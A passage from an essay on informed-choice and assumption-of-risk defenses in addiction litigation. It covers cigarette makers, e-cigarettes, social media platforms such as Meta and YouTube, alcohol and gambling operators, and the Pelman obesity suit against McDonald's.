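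His comparison is persuasive for severe addiction but less so for mild dependence, such as a coffee drinker's morning headache, so courts would need a threshold. Even if courts recognized addiction as an injury, a company could still use the informed-choice defense and argue that the smoker knew about addiction and accepted the risk. But a smoker could sue before she developed cancer, and the jury would have to consider what she knew about addiction in particular. The evidence that smokers understood the danger is weakest for addiction.

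Lawyers tried to establish such a claim nationwide in the 1990s. Dianne Castano, whose late husband, Peter, had smoked, and several smokers sued the major tobacco companies for the injury of nicotine addiction alone. On February 17, 1995, a federal judge in Louisiana allowed them to proceed on behalf of "all nicotine dependent persons" in the country (Walton, *Castano v. American Tobacco Company*). By leaving out cancer, the plaintiffs avoided having to prove what had caused each person's disease.

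The class included any regular smoker whom a doctor had warned about the health effects and who had not quit. The plaintiffs treated smoking after a warning as a sign of addiction, while the companies had always used it to show that a smoker accepted the risk. Under the plaintiffs' trial plan, the jury would decide once, for the whole class, whether the companies' deception ruled out a "personal choice" defense.

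The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, dissolved the class in May 1996. In *Castano v. American Tobacco Co* (1996), Judge Jerry Smith gave several reasons:

- The trial judge had not considered how much state laws differed, including on assumption of risk.
- Each smoker might have to prove that he or she had relied on the companies' statements.
- No American court had ever tried a claim for addiction as an injury, so nobody knew which questions would dominate a trial.
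- A single verdict covering millions of people would put enormous pressure on the companies to settle, even if their case was strong.

These are good reasons not to try millions of claims together, but they do not rule out addiction as an injury. The court did not decide whether addiction is an injury or whether the companies had manipulated nicotine, a theory it called "novel and wholly untested".

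The lawyers then filed class actions in individual states. The ruling had left that option open, as a lawyer told the Los Angeles Times. In 1999, Kearns reported in the New York University Law Review that courts were mostly refusing the state class actions as well, and argued that these suits faced the same obstacles. By then the states had settled their own suits against the companies for $206 billion.

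Much the same happened with opioids. According to Lemann's *The Opioid Litigation's Challenge for Tort Theory*, individuals who sued the manufacturers over harms from their own addictions all lost, while cities, counties and tribes did much better suing over harm to the public.

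## Can children accept a risk for themselves?

The US Surgeon General reported in 2012 that 88 percent of adult daily smokers had tried their first cigarette by 18, and 99 percent by 26. A company that says smokers accepted the risk with their first cigarette is therefore usually relying on a teenager's decision. Social media companies that make the same argument rely on the decisions of even younger customers.

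### What the law lets a child accept

American law sets no single age at which a person can accept a danger. To decide whether a child was careless, courts usually compare him with a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience. Below a certain age, the law treats children as incapable of carelessness. That age is seven in Illinois and five in the American Law Institute's more recent summary. Immaturity matters even more for assumption of risk, which depends on what the injured person actually understood. A nine-year-old may know that the ice on a pond is thin without understanding that he could fall through and die.

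Older children can sometimes make serious decisions alone. In 1987 the Supreme Court of Tennessee held that a 17-year-old had been mature enough to consent to back treatment from an osteopath without her parents' consent. The court presumed that children can consent to medical care only from the age of 14. But minors can cancel most contracts, including those with online services, and legislatures are even stricter about dangerous products. Since December 2019, nobody under 21 has been able to buy cigarettes legally anywhere in the United States.

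When a law is meant to protect people too young to protect themselves, as a ban on child labor is, courts generally do not let a defendant argue that the child agreed. A cigarette maker may be less to blame for an illegal sale to a child if a shop made the sale, but that does not make the child's choice a valid acceptance of the risk.

Research supports treating adolescents differently from adults even when they understand a risk. The psychologist Laurence Steinberg and his colleagues tested 935 people aged 10 to 30 and reported in 2009 that basic reasoning reached adult levels by about 16, while resistance to peer pressure, impulse control and concern for the future kept developing for years afterward. A 16-year-old may therefore meet the knowledge condition without fully meeting the capacity condition. She may understand a warning label as well as her mother does and still be much worse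 at acting on it when a friend offers her a cigarette.

Companies can fairly reply that capacity grows gradually and that some 16-year-olds are more prudent than some adults. A shop cannot test each customer's judgment, so a fixed age makes sense for sales. A jury can examine the individual plaintiff's judgment, and it might reasonably assign a well-informed 17-year-old a small share of the fault.

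### Why a parent's permission is not enough

Doctors distinguish a parent's permission from a patient's consent. The American Academy of Pediatrics recommended in 1995 that doctors seek the parent's informed permission and, where possible, the child's agreement, which it called assent. Parents hold their authority for the child's benefit, so it has limits. In a 1944 case about a girl who sold religious magazines on the street, the US Supreme Court wrote that parents "may be free to become martyrs themselves" but may not make martyrs of their children. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a right to an "open future", which adults violate if they close off choices the child should later make for herself. A lasting addiction plausibly closes off such choices.

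Most courts apply a similar limit to exculpatory clauses. In 2006 the Supreme Court of New Jersey refused to enforce a release signed by the mother of a 12-year-old who later broke his leg at a commercial skate park. It did so partly because the operator could inspect the park and insure against accidents, and the child could not. The court did enforce the mother's agreement to arbitrate disputes, because that changed only where her son could bring his claim.

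Courts disagree about releases that parents sign for their children. In 1998, Ohio's supreme court upheld one that protected a nonprofit soccer club, reasoning that the threat of lawsuits would drive away the volunteers who ran it. That is a good reason to protect children's soccer, but it does not apply to a large company that sells a product for profit.

Parents have to accept some risks for their children, who could otherwise never ride a bicycle. A mother who lets her son skate accepts the risk that he may fall, but not the risk that the ramp is rotten. Her permission also fails the bearing condition, because her son would suffer any injury that results from her choice.

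### Replacement customers

Cigarette companies knew how young their customers started. Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, argued in a 1973 memorandum on new brands for young people that to survive in the long term "we must get our share of the youth market". A 1984 Reynolds report called younger adult smokers, whom the company defined as those aged 18 to 24, "the only source of replacement smokers". The company could legally compete for this group. But the same report estimated that fewer than a third of smokers start after 18, so the company understood that most of its replacement customers had begun as minors.

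In 1988 Reynolds began advertising Camel in the United States with a cartoon camel, Old Joe, better known as Joe Camel. Paul Fischer and colleagues tested how well young children knew him in a 1991 study in the medical journal JAMA. They asked 229 children aged three to six, at preschools in Georgia, to match cards showing 22 brand logos to 12 products pictured on a board. About 30 percent of the three-year-olds and 91 percent of the six-year-olds matched Old Joe with cigarettes. Roughly the same share of six-year-olds matched Mickey Mouse with the Disney Channel. A child guessing at random would have been right about 8 percent of the time.

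The sample included only 23 six-year-olds, so the famous 91 percent means 21 children. Reynolds objected that recognizing a character is not the same as wanting the product. Richard Mizerski, a marketing researcher, tested that objection in a 1995 study that Reynolds paid for. He also found that recognition of Joe Camel rose with age, but so did dislike of cigarettes. The industry's objection is therefore sound on this narrow point. Fischer's study showed that the advertising reached small children, but not that it made anyone smoke.

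Evidence on teenagers is more relevant, since six-year-olds do not buy cigarettes. A companion study in the same issue of JAMA found that Camel's share of the underage market rose from less than 1 percent before the campaign to 33 percent. Federal surveys found a much smaller rise, from 8 percent of adolescent smokers in 1989 to 13 percent in 1993. Even that increase could have come from teenage smokers switching brands, as Reynolds maintained. The company retired the camel in 1997, and the 1998 settlement between the states and the major cigarette makers banned cartoons in cigarette advertising.

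The same dispute arose over e-cigarettes. Juul launched its device in 2015 with young-looking models, bright colors and heavy use of social media. Massachusetts later alleged that the company had bought advertising on websites for children, including Nickelodeon's. By 2019, more than a quarter of American high school students said in a federal survey that they had used an e-cigarette of any brand in the past month. Juul said that it had never aimed at minors and that it made the device to help adult smokers switch. A fast dose of nicotine does help smokers switch, but it can also addict a 15-year-old who has never smoked.

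Juul agreed in 2022 to pay $438.5 million to 33 states and Puerto Rico, and in 2023 to pay $462 million to six more states and the District of Columbia. It also settled with about 10,000 individuals and families. It admitted no wrongdoing, and the settlements did not resolve whether teenagers who vaped had accepted any of the risk.

### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

The plaintiff in the first social media addiction case to reach a jury was far younger when she started. Kaley, identified in court papers as K.G.M., began watching YouTube at six. Sources differ on whether she joined Instagram at nine (Huamani and Ortutay, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*, 2026) or 11 (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026), but both ages are below its minimum of 13. She testified that she was on social media "all day long" as a child and would run to the bathroom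 at school to check how many likes her posts had. She developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance.

She sued Meta, which owns Instagram, along with YouTube, TikTok and Snap. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, protects online companies from liability for what their users post, so the judge told jurors to disregard the content Kaley had seen. Her lawyers argued instead that the companies had designed their products negligently. They objected to several features:

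- feeds that never end
- videos that start playing automatically
- constant notifications
- filters that alter a user's face

They claimed that compulsive use was engineered. They showed jurors a Meta document that read, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens". According to another, 11-year-olds were four times more likely to return to Instagram than to a rival app.

The companies mostly disputed the cause of Kaley's problems rather than arguing that she had accepted a risk. Meta pointed to abuse at home described in her medical records and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube argued that it resembles television more than a social network, and said that she spent an average of about one minute a day on YouTube Shorts, its endless feed of short videos. Both companies mentioned the tools they offer for monitoring and limiting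 use.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came closest to an informed-choice defense when he asked why, if people were not having a good experience, "would they keep using the product?" The question is reasonable for an adult who can easily leave, but it is a weak defense when the user is nine years old or keeps using the product because she finds it hard to stop.

On March 25, 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found Meta and YouTube liable. Ten of the twelve jurors agreed, one more than California requires. They decided that the companies knew, or had reason to know, that their platforms were likely to be dangerous to minors and had failed to warn of this adequately. They awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation and assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube. After finding malice, oppression or fraud, they added punitive damages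 of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube.

The finding on warnings complicates the informed-choice defense. A six-year-old cannot make much use of a warning about compulsive use, so the companies would have had to warn her parents. That warning could help her parents supervise her better, but she still would not have accepted the risk herself.

Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in June to overturn the verdict or grant Meta and Google a new trial, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Both companies filed notices of appeal in July, ABC News reported in *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). At trial, their lawyers had repeatedly questioned whether the evidence involved content that Section 230 protects. If an appeals court finds that it did, the companies could win without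 a ruling on whether a child can accept the risk.

A second Los Angeles test trial might have shown whether another jury would reach the same result, but every defendant settled. Meta settled during jury selection, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*. Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled with the two teenage plaintiffs on November 2, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026).

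### New Mexico and the settlement with the states

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in Santa Fe ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms. New Mexico had sued under its Unfair Practices Act, so the jury had to count violations rather than measure one person's injuries. According to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), jurors were instructed to count people under 18 in the state who used the platform because they "were not properly informed of the alleged risks", or who would not have used it if they had been. They arrived at 75,000 and applied the maximum penalty of $5,000 to each.

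The instruction tests the knowledge condition across a whole population. Instagram alone averaged about 180,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico between 2018 and 2024, so the jury evidently did not assume that every young user had been misled. However, the jury's figure is an estimate and does not identify any particular teenager who would have stayed away.

A child who accepts some of a product's risks may not have accepted others. An internal Meta document from 2019 reported that 26 percent of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who seek out children for sexual abuse, were teenagers. A girl who joins Instagram to share photographs might understand that she could waste time or feel envious, but it would be hard to argue that she had also accepted the risk that the company's software would recommend her account to a predator.

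In August, after a second phase without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance. He ordered it to pay $567 million to reduce the harm, including $420 million for treatment, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). He compared the platforms to factories and the psychological harm to pollution. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that he also required warnings and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. Meta said it would appeal.

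Later that month, one week into a federal trial in Oakland, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, agreeing to pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years. About $5.3 billion of that depends on whether YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections and together contribute an equal sum, according to Ortutay and Chan (2026) in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. Texas made a separate deal worth more than $1 billion. Meta did not admit wrongdoing.

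The Meta settlement relies heavily on parents. It limits users under 18 to a combined two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram and blocks them from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either restriction, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). On the day she approved the agreement, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers asked how this would work for teenagers whose parents are unwilling or unable to monitor their accounts, the Daily Journal reported.

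A parent who lifts the two-hour limit so that her son can talk to his friends is deciding how he spends his evening. Meta may one day argue that she also accepted the risk for him, but under the reasoning of the New Jersey skate-park case, she could not give up his right to sue. The settlement does not waive that right either, and JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) explains that claims by individuals and schools can continue.

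The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires companies to notify a parent and get consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. Gonzalez Rogers ruled in June that Meta had not met those requirements, if the law applied to its platforms. Even if a parent had properly consented under that law, the consent would have covered only the use of the child's data and not the risk of an eating disorder.

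### Parents and other causes

Meta argues more broadly that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". The evidence supports the first part. The New Mexico court acknowledged that genes, family, neighborhood, abuse and poverty all affect young people's mental health, and that experts have offered many explanations for its recent decline. But the law does not require a defendant to be the only cause of an injury. Kaley had to prove that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, and Biedscheid called Meta's platforms "a significant contributing cause" of the state's crisis, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*.

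A troubled home can even strengthen the case against a company. A child who gets little attention from her parents may be more drawn to likes and notifications, and a company that knows many of its users are vulnerable has more reason to be careful. But it should not have to pay for harm that would have happened anyway. If abuse at home would have left a girl just as depressed without Instagram, then Instagram did not cause her depression, even if its design was harmful to others.

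The argument that parents should have taken the phone away is about responsibility rather than cause. It has some merit, since a parent who knows that her daughter scrolls until 3 a.m. and does nothing has probably let her down. But most courts refuse to count a parent's carelessness against the child's claim. In some states a jury can assign part of the fault to the parent, which may reduce what the company pays, but this does not mean that the child accepted the danger. The jurors in Kaley's case split the fault 70 and 30 percent between the defendants and assigned none to her family, though they may have been asked to compare only the defendants' conduct.

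Parents can share the blame only for dangers they could reasonably have known about. The states accused Meta of misleading families as well as young users. A company that reassured parents about its product has a weak argument that they should have been more worried.

### The adult who began as a child

Kaley was 20 at the trial and had spent most of her time on the platforms as a minor. The harder case is someone who has been an adult for decades. Suppose a woman starts smoking a pack a day at 14 and develops lung cancer at 60. She smoked for four years as a minor and 42 as an adult. The company can argue that whatever she failed to understand at 14, she made the same choice every day after she turned 18.

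Contract law offers some support for this. A 17-year-old who buys a car on credit can cancel the purchase. But if she keeps the car and keeps paying well after she turns 18, courts treat her as having ratified the contract, so it binds her. By the same reasoning, an adult who keeps smoking has ratified the habit she formed as a child.

The comparison with a car buyer works only if the smoker could have quit. Returning a car is inconvenient, but a smoker who is addicted by 18 to the cigarettes the company sold her has to go through withdrawal and overcome the addiction before she can reject the choice she made at 14.

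On the other hand, starting as a child does not excuse everything. People also acquire their diet, their religion and sometimes their trade as children, and can still be responsible for keeping them as adults. Responsibility depends on whether the adult had a fair chance to reconsider. A man who began using the product at 15, understood the danger and never wanted to stop has probably accepted the risk by 40 as fully as someone who began at 25, while a woman who has repeatedly tried to quit has not. Someone who quit for ten years and started again at 35 made a new decision as an adult, though the old addiction probably made it easier to relapse.

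The early years also do more damage than their number suggests. Richard Doll and Richard Peto, who studied smoking among British doctors, found in 1978 that the rate of lung cancer rises steeply with the length of time a person has smoked, by roughly the fourth or fifth power. Taking 4.5 as the power, the woman's risk at 60 compared with that of someone who started at 18 is

(46 ÷ 42)^4.5 ≈ 1.5

Starting four years earlier therefore raises her risk by about half, although those years make up less than a tenth of her time as a smoker. Even if she accepted the risk of smoking as an adult, she did not accept the risk added by starting early.

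Comparative fault can separate the decision to start smoking from the decision to continue better than an all-or-nothing rule can. A jury could reduce a smoker's award because she never tried medication or counseling, without counting her decision to start at 14 against her. But juries usually give a single percentage, so it is unclear how much of the 45 percent that one Florida jury assigned to Wanette Smith was for starting and how much was for continuing.

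The companies' argument is stronger for social media than for cigarettes. A 2022 Meta presentation reported that 18.3 percent of teenage Instagram users showed behaviors associated with problematic use in a given week. That is a lot of teenagers, but it suggests that most can control their use reasonably well, so an adult who stays on Instagram is more likely to be there by choice. However, that choice covers only what happens after she makes it. If a user developed an eating disorder at 13, keeping her account at 25 does not mean she accepted that harm. She may still lose her claim by waiting, because many states pause the deadline for a child's lawsuit only until the child turns 18.

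## Do alcohol and gambling firms' appeals to responsibility hold up?

Alcohol and gambling companies rarely deny that their products harm some customers. They urge people to "drink responsibly" or "gamble responsibly", which implies that the harm comes from how a person uses the product. That is more plausible for beer than for cigarettes, because people can drink beer in moderation. But while the usual informed-choice defense requires only that customers know the risk, this one also requires them to control it, which is often hardest for the people in most danger.

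### The Reno model

In gambling, the best-known version of this approach is the Reno model, which the psychologists Alex Blaszczynski, Robert Ladouceur and Howard Shaffer published in 2004. Under this model, operators have to inform customers, who then have to control their own gambling. *Measuring Responsible Gambling amongst Players*, a sympathetic account, places "ultimate responsibility" on the customer but also gives the industry a duty of care. A good operator helps players make well-informed choices and spend only the time and money they can spare. Many players need this help because they overrate their odds of winning or believe they can influence games of pure chance.

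Under the Reno model, operators must therefore do their part before they can appeal to the customer's choice. *Accessing Responsible Gambling Information from Casinos* reports two studies in which researchers posed as customers and asked casinos for information. Most operators did not meet their legal or social responsibility to protect customers. The researchers interpret the Reno model to mean that customers can make a truly informed decision only after governments and operators have educated and supported them. On that reading, most of these casinos could not use the model to blame a customer.

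The psychologist Jim Orford objects in *The Gambling Establishment and the Exercise of Power* that academic models of this kind help preserve the existing system by shaping how regulators think. That may explain the model's popularity, but it does not show that it is wrong. The evidence on results is a bigger problem. *Much Ado About Nothing?*, a review of harm reduction by gambling venue staff, found that staff focus on individual gamblers who show obvious signs of lost control, and that there is little evidence this works.

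### Testing the slogans

"Drink responsibly" does not tell anyone how much to drink, so a drinker who has six drinks can still think of himself as responsible. *Should I drink responsibly, safely or properly?*, an Australian study of such messages, cites official guidelines that did set limits of two standard drinks on any day, to limit lifetime risk, and four in one session, to limit the risk of injury.

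British bookmakers introduced the slogan "When the fun stops, stop" in 2015, with "fun" in larger letters than the other words. Philip Newall, a psychologist now at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues tested it with online roulette in an experiment published in 2022. They gave British gamblers money to bet and randomly assigned them to see the slogan in its original yellow design, a black-and-white version or no message. Neither version noticeably reduced how much people staked. A short game with researchers' money cannot show how the slogan affects someone trying to win back a month's wages, but it seems unlikely to work better on such a person.

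Other messages have done little better. According to *Designing Improved Safer Gambling Messages for Race and Sports Betting*, gamblers largely ignore generic slogans, especially on signs inside venues, and some messages backfire when shown to the wrong audience. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* covers nine studies of generic pop-up warnings, which had mixed results. In one, machine players who saw warnings while winning made the fewest spins, but those who saw them while losing did not slow down.

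### Who supplies the money

Companies defend these slogans by pointing to the typical customer, who drinks or bets moderately. But the typical customer does not supply the typical pound of sales. Baseline figures for England in 2014 in *Estimated Effects of Different Alcohol Taxation and Price Policies on Health Inequalities*, a modeling study, imply the following shares:

| Group | Share of drinkers | Share of alcohol drunk |
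|---|---|---|
| Moderate drinkers | 75% | 30% |
| Increasing-risk drinkers | 19% | 38% |
| Heavy drinkers | 6% | 32% |

The heavy drinkers averaged about 77 British units a week, or nearly eight bottles of wine. Their share of the industry's revenue was probably below 32 percent, because they bought about three-quarters of their alcohol in shops, where it is usually cheaper than in pubs. *Heavy drinking and contextual risk factors among adults in South Africa* reports a survey in Tshwane, the municipality that includes Pretoria, in which 53 percent of drinkers were classed as heavy and drank 93.9 percent of the alcohol.

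*Gambling consumption and harm*, a systematic review, describes a survey by Grönroos and colleagues of gambling in Finland in 2016. People with a gambling problem made up 2.8 percent of the sample but accounted for 18.8 percent of spending. On average, an operator therefore earns about as much from one problem gambler as from eight other customers.

These figures are rough, and the true share may be higher. According to *Concentration of gambling spending by product type*, surveys tend to miss the heaviest gamblers, who also underestimate their losses. *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers* points out that operators' account records, by contrast, show exactly what a person spent, but not whether that person has a gambling problem.

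People can also gamble or drink heavily without having lost control. In the Finnish survey, the 4.2 percent of gamblers who spent the most accounted for half of all spending, but only 29 percent of them had a gambling problem. The rest may have been wealthy or especially fond of gambling. Some heavy drinkers, too, could cut down if they wanted to.

Even so, the concentration of spending undermines any defense based on typical customers. If 97 gamblers in 100 choose freely, an operator can fairly say that its customers do, but not that its income comes from free choices when the other three provide almost a fifth of it. The operator also has a financial reason to keep those three playing, so it is a poor judge of whether they are in control. An operator could answer that it would survive on the remaining four-fifths, and judging by the Finnish figures it might, but then it would have little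 excuse for pursuing the rest.

Some alcohol advertisers have deliberately targeted heavy drinkers. *Recruiting the "Heavy-Using Loyalists of Tomorrow"* examines case studies in which the advertising industry described its own successes. According to one for Miller Lite, the brand "had to attract these young heavy drinkers" to become large and profitable. Another divided the market for Stella Artois, a strong lager, into three types of drinker, including "Headbangers". A company may legally compete for such customers, but it then has trouble presenting heavy drinking as a misuse of its product.

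### How games and apps keep people playing

Gambling machines have long used features that encourage another bet. One is the near miss, in which two matching symbols land on the line and the third stops just above or below it. The player has lost but feels close to winning. In a 2009 laboratory study, the neuroscientist Luke Clark and his colleagues found that people disliked near misses more than ordinary losses. Near misses still gave them a stronger desire to keep playing, but only when they had picked the symbol themselves.

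Modern slot machines also let a player bet on many lines at once. Someone who stakes $1 across 20 lines and gets 30 cents back has lost 70 cents, but the machine responds with the lights and sounds of a win. In a 2010 study by Mike Dixon and colleagues, novice players' skin responses to these disguised losses resembled their responses to real wins. A player who knows the odds can still misjudge how much they have won or lost over the past hour.

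Betting companies can go further because they can see who is losing. Several lawsuits describe "VIP hosts", employees who look after high-spending customers. *Sam A. Antar v. BetMGM, LLC* (Roth, 2025) recounts from the complaint that Sam Antar, a self-described problem gambler in New Jersey, exchanged more than 1,800 text messages with his hosts in about seven months and bet more than $24 million. They exchanged 47 messages on the day he told his host that he was going to stop.

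A New York complaint against DraftKings, one of the largest American betting companies, is similar. After one customer's heavy loss, a host allegedly offered to match a new deposit of up to $500 made that day, and sent him another promotion after he said he was behind on his bills. When a second customer set temporary limits on his betting, his host promised him new credits once the limits expired, according to Tushnet (2025) in *Reasonable consumers read promotion terms on a gambling app, court rules*. In a newer suit, bettors claim that the company uses artificial intelligence to find customers who tend to lose and sends them promotions, according to Law360's *DraftKings Uses AI To Exploit Losing Bettors, Suit Alleges*.

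No court has tested most of these claims at trial. FanDuel and DraftKings say they offer tools to help addicted gamblers slow down, CBS News' *Sports betting apps prod and entice fans* reported in September 2026. Bonuses also appeal to people who bet for fun, and customers can opt out of emails, texts and notifications, as *Direct gambling marketing, direct harm* (Rockloff, Browne and colleagues, 2026) points out. But if a company did promise a customer new credits for when his self-imposed betting limit ended, as alleged, it was engineering compulsion, because such a promise has no obvious purpose except to undo his decision to cut down.

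### Does an operator owe anything to a gambler in trouble?

The case for a duty to protect a gambler is strongest when he has asked for help. In June 2006 Graham Calvert, an English greyhound trainer, asked the bookmaker William Hill to bar him from telephone betting for six months. An employee agreed but never imposed the bar, and Calvert lost about £2 million. The High Court found that William Hill had taken on a duty to him and breached it, according to CMS's *Calvert v William Hill Credit Ltd*. The usual objection that protecting a gambler overrides his autonomy did not apply, because Calvert had asked for the protection.

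He still recovered nothing. The judge found that he would have ruined himself with other bookmakers anyway, though more slowly, and the Court of Appeal agreed later in 2008. The reasoning is standard, but if every bookmaker can argue that the gambler would have lost his money with the others, none has to pay, however many of them ignore his request to be excluded. The argument should be weaker where one request excludes a gambler from every licensed operator, as it now does for online betting in Britain.

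Without a request, courts ask whether the operator could tell that something was wrong. Harry Kakavas bet A$1.479 billion on baccarat at Crown's casino in Melbourne in 14 months and lost A$20.5 million. He said that Crown had lured him, a known problem gambler, with rebates on his losses and the use of its private jet. The High Court of Australia unanimously ruled in *Kakavas v Crown Melbourne Limited* (2013) that Crown had not knowingly exploited him. It reasoned that he could make rational decisions in his own interests, including to stop gambling for a while. Bigwood's *Still Curbing Unconscionability* places the ruling in a wider tendency of Australian judges to restrict relief for exploited parties in commercial dealings. The court's reasoning is open to question, because a person who can stay away from a casino one day may be unable to leave one on another.

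English courts have reached similar results. Lee Gibson, a landlord, lost more than £1.4 million on Betfair's exchange between 2009 and 2019. Psychiatrists agreed that he had a gambling disorder from at least 2015, but in *Lee Paul Gibson v TSE Malta LP (t/a Betfair)*, Birss (2025) upheld the finding that Betfair neither knew nor should have known about it. Gibson had hidden his problem and repeatedly shown the company that he could afford his losses.

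The family of Luke Ashton, who died by suicide in 2021, then argued for a wider duty. In November 2026 the High Court ruled against them, in part because the evidence did not show that he had a gambling disorder. The judge confined any duty to foreseeable psychiatric injury. According to *High Court gives important judgment on gambling operators' duty of care* (Andrews, 2026), published by the chambers of two of the company's barristers, an injury would probably be foreseeable only if the operator knew of a diagnosis or saw behavior so extreme that it showed a total loss of control. This standard gives an operator little legal reason to look for signs of trouble, though its regulator may require it to.

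American courts have mostly refused to recognize a duty to protect addicted gamblers, even when the gambler says the operator knew of the addiction. In Antar's case, a federal appeals court assumed that his factual allegations were true and still ruled against him in April 2025, noting that courts across the country had uniformly rejected such a duty for casinos. In December, a New York judge dismissed the claims against DraftKings, reasoning that they sought to get around the state's decision to legalize online gambling (JD Supra's *Southern District of New York rejects addiction and consumer fraud claims*). A federal judge in Philadelphia also dismissed claims against DraftKings in March 2026 and left the question to Pennsylvania's legislature (Times Observer's *DraftKings has no duty to protect addicts, court rules*, 2026). One plaintiff in that case said he had lost more than $350,000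 and that DraftKings took years to close his account after he asked.

Newer suits rely on product liability instead. Christopher Sage and Terry Thompson sued DraftKings, FanDuel and others in March 2026, claiming design defects and a failure to warn (Bloomberg Government, *NFL, DraftKings, FanDuel Sued Over Addictive Product Designs*, 2026). Both say they became addicted to microbets, or bets on events within a game. Sage put himself on Pennsylvania's self-exclusion list, but alleges that a DraftKings host kept trying to lure him back. In July the companies asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that a free app is not a product and that they have no duty to protect customers "from their own lawful wagering" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *FanDuel and DraftKings seek dismissal of lawsuit*, 2026). Three New Orleans bettors filed a similar proposed class action in the autumn (Tupikova, *FanDuel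 and DraftKings Sued in Louisiana Over Betting App Design*, 2026).

Claims of deception have done better, as they did against cigarette makers. In November 2025, federal judges let bettors in New Jersey and Illinois go ahead with claims that DraftKings had misled them about promotions. The Illinois case concerned bets advertised as "Risk Free" (Bloomberg Law's *DraftKings Users Advance Deception Suit Over 'Risk Free' Bets* (2025)).

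Most of these operators won without proving that the gambler had accepted the risk. Respect for a customer's autonomy is a good reason not to make operators stop him from betting, but it hardly justifies letting them keep tempting him after he has used that autonomy to exclude himself.

A problem gambler in Britain sued Sky Betting and Gaming for using his personal data and sending him marketing, and the trial judge ruled that his addiction had undermined his consent. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026). It held that consent under data protection law depends on what the customer outwardly did, and that his impaired ability to decide was irrelevant. An objective test is practical for a company with millions of customers, but consent of this kind cannot show that he chose freely to gamble.

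### Limits for everyone

By one estimate, problem gambling affects between 0.1 and 5.8 percent of people worldwide, and for most people gambling is recreation (*The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions*). Companies conclude that governments should focus on the minority with problems. Britain's Wine and Spirit Trade Association, quoted in *A comparative study of industry responses to government consultations*, objected that a higher minimum price for alcohol would hit all drinkers, including responsible ones, and do little to change the heaviest drinkers' behavior. Some at-risk customers also dislike limits. One moderate-risk gambler in a German focus group still considered himself responsible for his own gambling (*'Out of sight, out of mind'*).

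The objection has weight because a person who enjoys two beers a week has done nothing to justify a higher price. But the cost of a price rise depends on how much people drink. If every unit of alcohol in England had cost 10 pence more in 2014 and nobody had drunk less, the average moderate drinker would have paid about £29 more a year and the average heavy drinker about £400 more. Heavy drinkers in the poorest fifth of the population would have paid the most, about £487, which is a better argument against the measure than its effect on moderate drinkers. If the heaviest drinkers barely respond to price, as the association claimed, they are also unlikely to respond to a slogan.

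Other limits place very little burden on most customers. Since February 2025, British gambling operators have had to check for signs of financial vulnerability once a customer's deposits exceed withdrawals by more than £150 in 30 days, according to Clifford Chance's *UK Court of Appeal confirms no change to duties owed* (2025). *What do they say they are doing?* describes how Swedish regulation has also moved from voluntary self-help tools toward requiring operators to intervene. A ban on sending offers to people who have excluded themselves from gambling would not burden moderate gamblers.

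## Why can people in many US states not sue food companies over obesity?

Food companies also argue that customers are responsible for what they eat, and twenty-six states have adopted that argument in commonsense consumption acts, which bar or limit lawsuits against food sellers over obesity and related illness. Legislators were reacting mainly to one lawsuit, in which two New York minors blamed McDonald's for their weight and poor health.

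### *Pelman v. McDonald's*

Ashley Pelman and Jazlen Bradley, each with a parent, sued McDonald's in August 2002. They said eating its food had made them overweight and given them conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. They hoped to represent all minors in New York State who had bought and eaten the company's food. They accused McDonald's of deceptive marketing, selling food high in fat, salt, sugar and cholesterol, failing to warn customers about this, and selling addictive food.

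Robert Sweet, the federal judge in *Pelman v. McDonald's Corporation*, dismissed the complaint in January 2003 but let the plaintiffs amend it. Sweet (2003) began from the principle that eating fast food should have no legal consequences unless customers are unaware of the dangers. People who know, or reasonably should know, that large amounts are unhealthy cannot blame the company for what they choose to eat. "Nobody is forced to eat at McDonalds," he wrote, except perhaps the parents of small children. This reasoning was consistent with his public opposition to criminal penalties for drugs, which he based on the view that properly informed consumers should be free to buy even harmful substances.

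McDonald's relied on comment i, the American Law Institute's passage on good tobacco and good butter, but left out the sentence on tobacco when quoting it. Judge Sweet noticed the omission and observed that common knowledge of the dangers of smoking had not protected cigarette companies from liability when they altered nicotine levels to addict their customers.

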